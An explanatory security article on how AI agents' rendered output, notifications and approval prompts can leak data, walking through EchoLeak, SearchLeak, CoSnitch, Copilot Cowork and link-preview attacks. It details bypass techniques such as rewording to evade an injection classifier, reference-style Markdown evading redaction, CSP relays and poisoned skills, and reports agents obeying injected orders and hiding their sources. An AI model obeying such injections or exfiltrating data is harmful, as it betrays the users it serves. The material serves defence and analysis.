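# Security risks in how AI agents notify, ask and show things to their users

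## How an agent reaches its user, and why the channel needs limits

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and act for a user. The term has no settled definition yet, but the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses much the same description in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. Many questions about agent security concern what agents can access, such as files, mailboxes and bank accounts. A narrower question is what happens when an agent's output reaches its user.

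An agent has three channels to its user: display, notification and approval. For example, an assistant that looks after a work mailbox might display a summary of the overnight mail in its own window each morning, then send a notification to the user's phone when it finishes. If a mail needs an answer, the assistant drafts a reply and asks for approval before sending it. It isn't obvious how these channels could leak data or cause harm, because the output goes to the user, who owns the mailbox and is allowed to read everything in it.

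The trouble starts with the fact that the assistant's words are not entirely the assistant's. Other people write the mails.

### One sentence of a stranger's mail

The host application is the program the user sees, such as a chat client, editor, terminal or browser. It runs the agent and displays its output. As an example, we can trace a sentence from one of the overnight emails to the screen, supposing the sender is someone the user has never met.

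1. The stranger writes the sentence. At this point the stranger controls everything about it: the wording, the formatting, any web addresses it contains, and whether a human reader would notice it at all, since a mail can carry text that the eye does not see.
2. The host application fetches the mail through a tool and places it in the prompt, the one long text that the model reads, together with the developer's instructions and the user's request. The developer's code decides what goes in and in what order. The words are still the stranger's.
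3. The model writes the summary. Control is murky here. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the mail all bear on what comes out, and no line of code fixes how much each of them counts. The sentence may disappear, or come back in paraphrase, or come back letter for letter. It may also change what the model writes about the other mails.
4. The host application receives the summary as a string of characters and passes it to the renderer, the part of the program that turns text and markup into what appears on screen. Ordinary code is in charge again. The developer can settle here, once and for all, whether the address of an image turns into an image or stays an address.
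5. The user reads the result in the assistant's window. The stranger's name may appear nowhere in it.

The other two channels differ mainly at the fourth step. A notification usually goes to a messaging service whose own app renders it, so the developer gives up some control over how it is displayed. An approval request presents the text as a question with a button under it.

Prompt injection happens at the third step. It is text in a document, message or page that a model treats as an instruction although the user never gave it. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them, collects sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker. The Forum's brief also describes a rule of thumb that some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". Under this rule, an agent becomes dangerous when it can read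 private data, also takes in text from untrusted sources, and has some way to send information out. A suggested remedy is to let an agent have at most two of the three.

A developer who takes that advice might remove the mail assistant's ability to send anything and keep only the morning summary. That would stop the attack in the example, but it might not remove the third ingredient, because the renderer that displays the summary may also be able to communicate externally.

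### The software may act on the text, and the user may believe it

Chat programs commonly write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation in which a few characters mark a heading, a link or an image. Most of this markup only changes how the text looks, but some is active content, meaning markup or code that makes the renderer do something. To show an image, for example, the renderer has to request it from the address in the markup, and that address can include extra text. If a prompt injection has led the model to put private data into the address, the request delivers the data to whoever runs the server. This can happen without the user clicking anything or the agent calling a tool. EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, allowed this kind of data leak through rendering.

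A renderer may run code as well as fetch content. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a paper on web security and language models, gives the example of a bank's customer chatbot that does not clean its output, so a malicious user can get a script into the answer and have the browser execute it. This is called cross-site scripting (XSS). The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man warns in its public guidance that features that preview generated HTML may execute what is in it. A host application that opens links or files without asking creates another risk. Text can also have effects without looking like markup. Terminals respond to certain control characters, which, as MITRE notes in its catalogue of software weaknesses, can move the cursor, clear the screen and produce fake prompts.

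The second danger doesn't require active content. A plain sentence telling the user to call a certain number, or to sign in again at a certain site, contains nothing for a renderer to execute, but it may still work because it appears in the assistant's summary. In a mail program, the same sentence would appear under an unknown sender's name, and many people would ignore it. In the summary, it looks like something the assistant found worth mentioning, and a user who reads summaries instead of mail already trusts the assistant.

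Security practitioners call the first danger improper output handling. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in a list of risks kept by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, defines it as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before that output passes to other components. According to the entry, anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so an application that trusts the output gives that person indirect access to whatever the application does with it. The entry separates this from overreliance, which is depending too much on the accuracy of what a model writes. The distinction is useful but fits the mail example imperfectly, because the user there is mistaken about who is speaking, not about how accurate the assistant is.

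Improper output handling is still on the current edition of the list, which OWASP (2026) published in August, but is now tenth and last. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's reading of the document, the entry fell from fifth, further than any other, while its scope grew to expressly cover terminals and renderers that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output. The drop is weak evidence that the problem has shrunk. Three quarters of the ranking comes from a vote among practitioners and one quarter from public incident records, and an entry can sink simply because others rise. Advait Patel, a security developer quoted by ReversingLabs, says this one dropped "because everything above it got more urgent, not because output handling got safe."

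### Why the model cannot be its own filter

The developer's instructions could forbid the model to show external images or links taken from emails, and require it to give a warning whenever a message seems to contain orders. Such instructions probably help somewhat, but security can't rest on them, because the model that applies them has also just read the stranger's text.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection. In SQL injection, somebody types text into a form and a database executes part of it as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never reads the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives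 one run of text and predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all of it. Developers can train a model to prioritise their instructions, or mark outside text as data, but neither method creates a true separation inside the model. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that somebody without its privileges can manipulate into using them.

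Filters that look for suspicious phrases fare no better, since an attacker can rephrase indefinitely. Measurements up to late 2025 support this pessimism. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past all 12 of the defences they tested against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success against most of the 12 was originally reported as near zero.

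Newer models may well resist better, but if a model catches 99 attempts in 100, somebody who sends a thousand emails can still expect about ten to get through, and emails cost little to send. A renderer that never loads outside images stops that particular leak in all thousand cases, whatever the emails contain. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same distinction between probabilistic controls, which lower an attacker's success rate, and deterministic ones, which fix what the agent can reach. It recommends using both, because deterministic controls alone may make an agent too much less useful. That seems right for an agent as a whole. But a deterministic rule for what a renderer may fetch or run is available and often sacrifices little usefulness, so there is less reason to rely on a probabilistic one. The 2026 OWASP list gives similar general advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's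 *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. It recommends assuming that something will eventually bypass the model's instruction boundary, and limiting what the model's outputs can reach.

### What web developers already do with strangers' text

Websites that display public comments have faced a simpler version of this problem for decades. A comment may contain a script, and if the site copies it into the page unchanged, every visitor's browser will run it. Web developers therefore treat outside text as untrusted by default and have standard tools for handling it safely.

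The bluntest defence is output encoding, which replaces characters that have a special meaning in markup with equivalents that the browser displays as text, so a script appears on the page instead of running. A site that wants to keep some formatting uses a sanitiser, code that removes or neutralises active content before display but leaves formatting such as bold type and lists. The browser can also enforce a content security policy (CSP), a list of the addresses from which a page may load images, scripts and other resources. Because the policy applies to the page's requests rather than its text, it blocks an image that the sanitiser missed unless the image's address is on the list. Neither the sanitiser nor the policy has to judge whether the text is malicious, a judgement that language models get wrong.

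OWASP recommends encoding and a strict content security policy for model output too, and tells developers to treat the model like any other user of the application. The reason is that the model mixes content from different sources. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on agents that browse the web, points out that browsers isolate content from different origins (roughly, different sites), whereas an agent's input flattens a page into one text or image and erases those boundaries. A third party's content then sits next to the site's own, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. The host application cannot identify which sentences of a summary came from the third party, so the safe course is to treat the whole summary as if the third party had written it.

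These defenses make an agent's output less useful. Blocking outside images in a summary stops leaks through them but also removes charts and logos, and addresses that aren't clickable are inconvenient. Some developers look for a compromise, such as the link safety systems described by the Frontier Model Forum, which let an agent automatically fetch only addresses that are already publicly indexed. This excludes any address an attacker has made up to carry somebody's data. The protection is also incomplete, because encoding depends on the destination and a content security policy applies only in browsers. Text that is harmless in a web page may not be harmless in a terminal.

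The web's safeguards also assume that a person performs each action and sees each page. Browsers hold back certain operations until the user has clicked something, ask before a site may use the camera, and show the site's origin in the address bar. *What It Is, Not What It Says* observes that this assumption no longer holds when an agent drives the browser, and argues that the oversight has to move into code outside the model "that page content cannot persuade." For consequential steps, such as the mail assistant's reply, developers usually bring the person back with an approval question, and it matters a good deal who writes that question.

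### Two older ideas about showing and signing

Designers of signature systems have long required that "what you see is what you sign", meaning that the signer must see exactly what the signature covers. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply this requirement to agents. They note that it fails whenever the display belongs to a party that gains from a mismatch between what is shown and what is signed, and that the classical remedy is a trusted path, a protected connection between trusted code and the human. *I-HITL* (2026), a paper on human approval, gives a usable test for the display end of such a path: an adversary must be unable to show the human a request that appears to come from the trusted component, whether by covering the real request or by imitating it. The same paper explains that the button alone is not enough, because a press carries a single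 bit, which records that the human agreed, and only the display ties that agreement to a particular message.

In its simplest form, the mail assistant fails this test because the agent usually controls the window in which the question appears. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent, under an attacker's control, adds a blind copy to an outside address and leaves it out of its description. If the approval question shows only that description, the user can't see the problem. They propose a trusted display instead, which is built from the pending action itself by code the agent can't influence. It names both recipients and puts the agent's own explanation in a box marked as untrusted. The researchers gave both versions to 15 current language models acting as automated approvers, and all 15 approved the first and refused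 the second. No people took part, so the result shows that the missing information determines the decision of a reader who checks, but not how many human users would check. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), which proposes a similar display for browser agents, states the principle behind both designs. The model should be treated as untrusted when the user confirms an action, because a defence that takes the user's evidence from the model lets the attacker into the part of the system that everything else relies on.

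Users can answer carelessly even when an agent's question is truthful. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* calls checking risky actions with the user the last line of defence, but the Frontier Model Forum worries that users who passively click through such checks get only the illusion of oversight. This concern grows with approval fatigue, where users pay less attention after many mostly harmless prompts.

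## Images in Microsoft 365 Copilot's answers

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Microsoft's office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the mail, files, internal sites and Teams chats that the employee can open, and copies the relevant pieces into the model's prompt. Only people inside the organisation can ask it questions, but anyone can send them email, and Copilot may retrieve those emails. Copilot therefore had the first two parts of the "lethal trifecta", access to private data and exposure to untrusted content. The third part is a way to communicate externally. Copilot could not send mail on its own, but in 2025 and again in 2026, researchers found that the images its answers could contain provided such a way.

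### What the request for a picture gives away

When the browser requests an image, the request includes any private data that the model has put in the image's address. The first part of the address names a server. The rest usually names a file, but the server's owner decides how to interpret it, so a six-digit number can replace the file name and be recorded in the server's log. No image needs to exist at that address. The server can return an error, which the user sees as a broken-image symbol, or a single transparent pixel, which the user doesn't see.

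Mail programs often block remote images because requesting one reveals when somebody opened the message. The sender has to write the image's address before sending the mail, so the address can contain only what the sender already knew. But a model writes the address after reading the user's data, which lets an attacker use the image request to steal that data.

Microsoft describes this route in its account of how it defends against prompt injection, along with a slower version in which the user has to click a link to the address. Neither version is unique to Copilot. The developer Simon Willison (2025), in a short post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak stands out for the number of defences it had to get past.

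### EchoLeak, layer by layer

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). SiliconANGLE reports in *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) that Aim held back the details until the fix was in place. Aim published them on 11 June. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

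The most detailed account is *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, by the head of the lab, Itay Ravia (2025). The attack started with an ordinary-looking email from outside the organisation. Copilot reads such an email only if it seems relevant to a user's question, so the researchers wrote a long email that touched on many common office subjects. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything in it, though they still have to ask Copilot a question to which the email seems relevant.

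Microsoft had placed a classifier to catch prompt injections before they reached the model. Aim Labs got past it by phrasing the instructions as a request to the email's recipient, with no mention of AI. Work email consists largely of requests to the recipient, so a classifier strict enough to block this one would probably block a lot of legitimate mail too. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections are scarce, so classifiers have little good data to train on.

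At a later stage, Copilot removed external links from its answers before the user could click them, so that only safe destinations, such as internal pages, would remain. In Markdown, a link's address usually follows its text directly, but in the reference style the text has a label and the address appears elsewhere in the answer. The redaction code recognised the usual form but missed the reference style, which the renderer also supported. This gap alone was enough to put a clickable link on the screen with private data in its address.

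The underlying fault, long known in web security, is that two programs interpret the same text by different rules. A filter that searches text for forbidden patterns has to recognize every form the renderer accepts, including rare ones. It is safer to have the renderer list the links and images in the text and to check that list before anything is displayed, because then only the renderer's rules apply.

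Images removed the need for a click, because the browser would try to request them as soon as it displayed the answer. Markdown's syntax for images is almost the same as its syntax for links, so the redaction code should have removed external images too, but it also missed images written in the reference style.

At this point the content security policy stopped the browser from contacting a server that wasn't on Microsoft's list. But the list, which Ravia reprints, was broad. It has nearly thirty distinct entries, and more than a third are wildcards that cover every subdomain of a site. The researchers searched the listed services for one that would fetch an outside address on request. A SharePoint function did so, but only if the victim had first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams function did so without any such condition. The browser requested a picture from Teams,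 which the policy permitted, and Teams passed the request on to the attacker's server with the private data still in the address. The policy couldn't prevent this because it doesn't control what a permitted server does with a request.

Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, a weaker safeguard that might have led the victim to the strange email. But the email contained an instruction to its reader never to mention it, and Copilot complied. Reddy and Gujral point out that the victim would have noticed at most a broken image. The host application could prevent the model from omitting sources by compiling the list from its own record of what it retrieved, though the list would be longer and include documents that contributed nothing to the answer.

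EchoLeak got past two deterministic rules, the link filter and the content security policy, as well as a classifier. Both rules worked as coded, but a deterministic rule guarantees only what it checks, and these checked for less than Microsoft wanted to prevent. The content security policy was still harder to defeat than the classifier. Getting past the classifier took a change of wording, while getting past the policy took what Ravia calls "some tedious digging" through Microsoft's services, and Microsoft could close the hole for every customer at once.

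Aim Labs traces the problem back to the model's prompt. It calls the flaw an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source lead the model to use trusted data that the source has no right to see. Reddy and Gujral therefore recommend keeping outside emails apart from internal documents in the prompt, but concede that Copilot might then miss relevant information. They suggest, for example, wrapping outside text in tags and instructing the model not to obey anything between them. Like other ways of marking outside text, tags don't truly separate it from other text inside the model. Reddy and Gujral also report that Microsoft began to strip reference-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content. This can't replace a check on the output, because a model can write the same Markdown even when the email contains none.

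### SearchLeak and the unfinished answer

About a year later, on 15 June 2026, the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes a second leak through an image, this time in Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search. The attack chains three flaws, catalogued together as CVE-2026-42824. The attacker's instructions came in a link rather than an email. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address with a search query already filled in, and Copilot treated the query's text as instructions. The attack no longer depended on Copilot retrieving a particular email, but the victim had to click the link. Because the domain was Microsoft's own, filters that check where a link leads were unlikely to block it.

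Copilot would then search the victim's mailbox and write an answer containing an image with the result in its address. Varonis demonstrated this with an email's subject line, which can be sensitive because services often put security codes there.

To guard against dangerous markup in Copilot's answers, Microsoft's sanitiser wrapped the output in a code block, so that the browser would show the markup as text instead of acting on it. But the sanitiser ran only once the answer was complete. Chat programs usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, which is known as streaming, and during that phase Copilot sent the raw markup to the browser. The browser requested the image as soon as the image's markup was complete, before the sanitiser ran.

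Programmers call this a race condition, meaning that the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first. Varonis recommends sanitising at render time instead of afterwards, so that no piece of the answer enters the page before the sanitiser has checked it. Users can still see plain words as they arrive, because the renderer only needs to hold back a piece of markup until its end arrives and the sanitiser can check it, which usually takes a fraction of a second. The extra work falls mostly on the developer, who needs a sanitiser that can handle half-finished text.

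The content security policy was the next defence after the sanitiser and would have blocked a direct request to the attacker. But it allowed images from Bing, which has a search-by-image function that fetches a picture from a supplied address for analysis. The victim's browser contacted Bing, and Bing's servers then contacted the attacker. The Teams relay worked the same way through a different Microsoft service. Bing and all its subdomains were already on the allow-list that Ravia published in 2025, so anyone who checked whether each entry fetches addresses on behalf of strangers could have found this relay a year earlier. Varonis now advises security teams to check their own allow-lists for services that do this.

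### How severe, and did anybody use them?

Published accounts disagree about the severity of both flaws. The usual measure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns the answers to a few fixed questions into a number from 0 to 10. GCVE's public database entry for EchoLeak, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists a score of 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft and NIST both assumed that the attack needs no action from the user. Only Microsoft counted an effect beyond the vulnerable component and a slight ability to alter data.

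For SearchLeak the order is reversed, with NIST's score of 7.5 above Microsoft's 6.5. Microsoft's official record, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), gives that medium score but also labels the flaw "Critical" on Microsoft's separate severity scale. *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a page in a vulnerability tracker, includes a change history that shows why the scores differ. Microsoft entered that the attack requires user interaction, while NIST's analysis of 8 June entered that it doesn't. Varonis' attack requires a click, so Microsoft's score fits the published facts better. NIST's entries for the two flaws are identical, so its score doesn't reflect the need for a click, which was the one practical advantage SearchLeak's victims had.

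Press reports disagree about the scores. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gives both correctly. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* disputes the 7.5 and says that the National Vulnerability Database shows 6.5 as well. That contradicts the change history, but the correction may have been slow to spread, since *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026), on the tracker vuln.today, gives 19 June as the date the score changed from 6.5 to 7.5. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reports "10/10 critical", which appears in neither Microsoft's nor NIST's assessment. It may be a misreading of Varonis' statement that Microsoft gave the flaw its maximum severity rating.

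No one is known to have used either flaw in a real attack. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected by EchoLeak, and Microsoft's record for SearchLeak lists exploitation as "No". These assurances rest largely on Microsoft's word. Customers could hardly have checked for themselves, because the victim's browser contacted only Microsoft addresses, which looks normal in an office that runs on Microsoft software. Microsoft fixed both flaws on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

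### CoSnitch left by another door

On 18 August 2026 Varonis disclosed another leak, in Copilot Personal. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) counts it as the company's third Copilot flaw of the year, after SearchLeak and an earlier one named Reprompt. Like SearchLeak, it began with a click on a genuine Microsoft link containing a prompt, which ran without the user's confirmation. This time the data did not leave through an image.

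Copilot can fetch a web page to summarise it. The injected prompt had Copilot collect private data, for instance from a connected Gmail account, put the data into the address of a supposed web page and fetch that page. Copilot made the request itself through a tool call, without involving the renderer. Varonis found that the prompt ran to the end even if the victim closed the tab immediately after it loaded, whereas an attack that relied on displaying an image might not finish. Another flaw, which also didn't depend on display, let a web page plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory when the user asked for a summary of the page.

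CoSnitch would have worked even with a perfect sanitiser and an empty image allow-list. Preventing it requires restricting the fetching tool, for example to addresses that are already publicly indexed, as in the link safety systems that the Frontier Model Forum describes. To find out whether private data can leave, a developer has to check every component that will request an address the model has written, including the renderer, which people tend to forget.

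Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025. It says Microsoft shipped patches about eight months later, on the day of the disclosure. The company has seen no evidence of exploitation.

### Microsoft's stated defence

Microsoft combines probabilistic and deterministic defences against prompt injection. The probabilistic defences begin with carefully written developer instructions and a technique that Microsoft calls Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. Spotlighting puts random delimiters around the text, inserts a special symbol between the words, or encodes the whole text in a form that the model can decode. The developer's instructions tell the model not to obey marked text. A classifier called Prompt Shields checks for known kinds of injection. When it finds one, the application can block the text or take another defensive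 step.

Microsoft doesn't claim that this catches everything. It says it aims to design systems so that an injection that gets through has no security impact, and compares this to operating system protections that stop a memory error from becoming a break-in. Its main measure against data leaks is to block known routes deterministically, as it did after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through Markdown images. It took similar steps against certain untrusted links. Organisations can use sensitivity labels and access controls to limit what Copilot may read, which reduces the loss if other protections fail. Asking for the user's consent is the last resort.

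Blocking known routes leaves undiscovered ones open. Microsoft says it responds to each report by looking for variants and protecting against the whole class of problem. Yet EchoLeak used the same kind of image written differently, and SearchLeak used an image at a different moment with a different relay. Three reports of leaks through images suggest that blocking routes one at a time is a slow way to close off the class. The alternative is a rule that limits which requests the renderer may make when it displays text the model has written.

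### One code under four renderer policies

Suppose an employee asks a mail assistant to summarize the morning's messages. One message contains the sign-in code 482913. Another contains an injection that makes the model add an image to the summary, with an address that names the attacker's server and ends in 482913. The attacker already has the employee's password and is waiting at the sign-in page. If the renderer loads the image when the summary appears, the attacker's server receives the code. The Next Web notes that such codes often remain valid for several minutes, so the attacker would have time to sign in with it.

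If the renderer loads every image, the browser requests the address immediately and the attacker reads 482913 in a server log. The request also reveals the employee's network address and when the summary appeared on the screen. This policy is the most pleasant for the user because photographs, logos and charts from any site appear automatically, including any picture the attacker supplies.

With an allow-list, the browser refuses to load a picture from any server that isn't on the list. This keeps the code from reaching the attacker's server, but the user loses pictures from every site that the developer didn't think of. One unsafe entry can defeat the protection. If a listed service fetches other addresses on request, the attacker can have the model write that service's address with the hostile address inside it, and the service then sends the code to the attacker. Wildcards are a particular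 worry where a service rents space to the public. An entry for all of SharePoint covers the employer's own sites and also any site that an attacker has opened there. A short list of servers that only deliver the developer's own files avoids both problems, though it excludes most of the pictures that made an allow-list attractive.

An image proxy is a server belonging to the host application that fetches each picture and passes it to the browser, so the browser never contacts outside servers. This hides the employee's network address, but the proxy still has to request the picture from the address in the answer, which still ends in 482913. Reddy and Gujral list an image proxy, alongside a strict content security policy, as a control that blocks the leak, but this is true only of a proxy that refuses some addresses. A proxy designed to fetch every address it receives still sends the data to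 the outside server, as Teams and Bing did unintentionally.

A better proxy would fetch only addresses that appear exactly in the messages the application retrieved. The model then can't compose a new address around the code. It can still choose among addresses that the attacker supplied in advance, and a choice between two pictures reveals one bit, much like the covert channels through tool calls that Microsoft describes. A six-digit code contains about twenty bits, so leaking it this way is slower but still possible. The application can remove the choice by fetching every picture in the retrieved messages before the model writes anything. The requests then reveal that the assistant retrieved the attacker's message, but nothing about the contents of the other messages. This adds a lot of traffic and a short delay, and the developer has to run and secure a server.

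The last policy is to load no remote images at all. The renderer drops the image or prints its address as plain text, so displaying the summary sends nothing to anyone. This works regardless of which server the address names, how the model wrote the markup or which relays exist. The user loses outside logos, photographs and charts, which matters in an assistant used to compare products but much less in a summary of the morning's mail. The application can still show pictures it already holds, such as attachments, and charts that its own code draws from the data. This seems the right default for text that may contain a stranger's words, with a strict allow-list as a backup in case the sanitiser misses something.

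If implemented carelessly, this policy can bring the leak back. Some renderers might replace a blocked image with a clickable link, and clicking it would deliver the code just as loading the image would have. The policy also applies only in the assistant's own window. If the agent puts the same address into a message, whether the image loads depends on another program, which is the problem in the Copilot Cowork case.

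## Messages an agent sends to its own user

An assistant that never loads remote images in its own window can still send a message that contains one. If the mail program or chat client that displays the message loads the image, it leaks the data in the image's address, as happened with Copilot's answers. Many host applications ask the user for approval before sending anything, but a message to the agent's own user is the most likely kind to be sent without it.

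### Why these messages often skip approval

Requiring the user to approve outgoing messages mainly keeps the agent from telling the wrong person something. An email to a client can reveal a secret or commit the user to a price, and the user can't reliably take it back. Neither risk seems to exist when the agent writes to its own user, who may already have access to everything the agent can read.

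Asking permission before each message would also defeat the purpose of scheduled briefings, which are one of the more useful things an agent can do. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, a help page for its agent Copilot Cowork, suggests the request "Send me a daily briefing every morning at 9 AM." If the agent asked permission every morning before sending the briefing, the user would have to open the assistant to answer, and might as well read the briefing there.

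This reasoning is sound as long as only the user learns anything from the message. But the agent passes the text to a messaging service, which may process the links in it, and an app on the user's device then displays it. Either the service or the app may contact a server named in the text. A rule that checks only the "To" line misses this server, which for security purposes is a second recipient, chosen by whoever influenced the text.

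### Copilot Cowork's messages in Teams

Copilot Cowork carries out whole tasks in Microsoft 365, such as writing documents, scheduling meetings, sending mail and posting in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. It runs in Microsoft's cloud and has the same access to files and mail as its user. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026 by the security company PromptArmor, reported a leak through the messages Cowork sends. Cowork sent mail and Teams messages to the active user without asking first, and users had no setting to change this. The messages could contain images from outside servers. When the user opened a message, their mail or chat program requested the images from those servers.

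PromptArmor's demonstration started with a skill, a file of instructions that Cowork loads when a task calls for it. People share skills online, and the victim had uploaded one with a prompt injection in five of its 81 lines. When the victim asked Cowork to review the week's work, Cowork loaded the skill and followed the injected instructions. It found the victim's recent files and obtained a pre-authenticated download link for each, which lets anyone who has the link download the file. It then put these links into the addresses of images in a Teams message to the victim. When the victim opened the message, the links were sent to the attacker's server, and the attacker could download the files.

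The download links made this leak much larger than the theft of a six-digit code. An image's address is too short to hold a financial spreadsheet, but it can hold a link to download one.

The victim had little chance of noticing in time. Cowork's record of the task listed a Teams action, but clicking on it didn't show the message's content. The victim could read the message only by opening it in Teams, which caused the leak.

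PromptArmor first ran the attack with Cowork's model selection on "auto", which switched between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It then selected Opus 4.7 directly, and the same injection succeeded again. PromptArmor reports that the attack ran to completion in all five trials, but doesn't break the figure down by model. Five trials show that the attack was practical but can't establish a precise success rate, since an attack that works 55% of the time would still succeed five times in a row about once in twenty. Opus 4.7, the more advanced model, leaked more. It searched more thoroughly for recent documents and included every file from that week's Cowork sessions.

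A skill is a good place for an attacker to put an injection, because users install skills so that the agent will follow them. A model might ignore the same five lines more often in a stranger's email. PromptArmor says the attack doesn't depend on the injection's source, which could also be a web page or an outside tool server, but the trials it describes used the skill. Whatever the source, once the model decided to send the message, nothing would have stopped it.

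Scheduled tasks make the problem worse. A weekly review is an obvious task to automate, and a poisoned skill would then take effect every week with nobody watching. Microsoft notes that Cowork may ask for the necessary approvals when the user sets up such a task, so that it can run unattended later. The user can approve a recipient and a purpose at that point, but can't check the content of messages that haven't been written yet.

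### Microsoft's documentation and the present status

In its guide to using Cowork, Microsoft wrote that the agent "asks for your permission before taking sensitive actions", such as sending an email or posting in Teams. Microsoft's FAQ also says that Cowork takes no sensitive action without the user's explicit consent. PromptArmor found that Cowork didn't ask for consent when the user was the recipient. This is consistent with Microsoft's statements if Microsoft doesn't regard messages to the user as sensitive, but few readers of the guide would have guessed that.

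Microsoft words this more cautiously on other pages. Its training page *Explore how Cowork works* says such actions "typically" pause for approval. The help page, updated in August 2026, says Cowork asks before "actions involving other people, such as sending emails or messages." That wording would fit an exemption for messages to oneself, though the page doesn't mention one.

PromptArmor published the finding as a design risk, not a specific bug, and Microsoft does not appear to have responded publicly. It is therefore unclear whether Cowork still sends messages to its own user without approval. Cowork has moved from a preview programme to general availability for work accounts, so more people would be exposed if it does.

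PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a separate flaw in Cowork, in which a file-syncing service would request any address a malicious script gave it. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated it, though the fix did not concern messages.

Organisations can reduce the damage themselves by blocking downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, or of files with a certain sensitivity label. Cowork then can't obtain download links for those files. This is a serious restriction for employees, who can then view the files only in a browser and can't download, print or sync them, or open them in apps such as Word and Excel. Even with downloads blocked, a model could still leak a sentence from a file by copying it into an image's address.

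PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), a guide for administrators, also recommends prohibiting the "Don't ask again" option for actions such as sending mail. If a user selects this option, Cowork stops asking before similar actions in the same conversation. Prohibiting it is sensible for mail to other people, but has no effect on messages that Cowork already sends without asking.

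An agent can also expose private data by saving files to its user's own storage. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) describes a conference demonstration in which a poisoned skill had Cowork save private data to the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage. This violated no guardrail because Cowork hadn't shared the file with anyone, but the attacker had already broken into that OneDrive and read the file there. This attack is harder than the one through Teams because it requires a prior break-in. In both cases, Cowork's safeguards depended on who owned the destination, when they should have depended on who else could learn what arrived there.

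### Link previews leak without a click

A message can leak data without containing an image. When somebody posts a web address in a chat, many messaging apps fetch the page and show its title, a description and a picture below the message. Developers call this a link preview, or unfurling. Johann Rehberger, who had also reported the leak through Markdown images to Microsoft, warned that previews in Slack and Discord could leak private data from a chat that includes an agent. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) passed on his warning in August 2024.

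By February 2026 many more people were talking to their agents through messaging apps, and PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* showed that the problem had become widespread. In this attack, a prompt injection leads the agent to put private data, such as a sign-in code, into the address of an ordinary link in its reply. When the messaging service requests that address to build a preview, it sends the data to the attacker's server.

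The preview triggers the same kind of request as a click, so data can leak without anyone clicking. Services such as Slack and Telegram send the request from their own servers, so the leak can happen while the user's phone is off, and the employer's network has no record of it. The Cowork attack required the user to open the message, but a preview may leak the data before the user knows that a message has arrived.

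PromptArmor's main example is OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through apps such as Telegram. Its default Telegram settings left users exposed. One line in the configuration file turns previews off, but this mostly protects people who already know about the problem. Months after the warning, OpenClaw's *Telegram*, the project's documentation for that app, still listed previews as on by default.

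PromptArmor also set up a public website where anyone could test whether their agent's messages caused previews and report which agent and app they had used. The test has ended. The table combines PromptArmor's statement about Telegram with results from two secondary accounts, Rankiteo's *Telegram, Microsoft and Slack* and Intelligibberish's *Link Previews Are Leaking Your Data to AI Agents Without a Click*.

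| Messaging app | Agent | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Teams | Copilot Studio | Exposed, with the largest share of insecure previews |
| Discord | OpenClaw | Exposed |
| Discord | BoltBot | Exposed |
| Slack | Cursor's Slackbot | Exposed |
| Snapchat | SnapAI | Exposed |
| Telegram | OpenClaw | Exposed with default settings |
| Slack | Claude | Less exposed |
| WhatsApp | OpenClaw | Less exposed |

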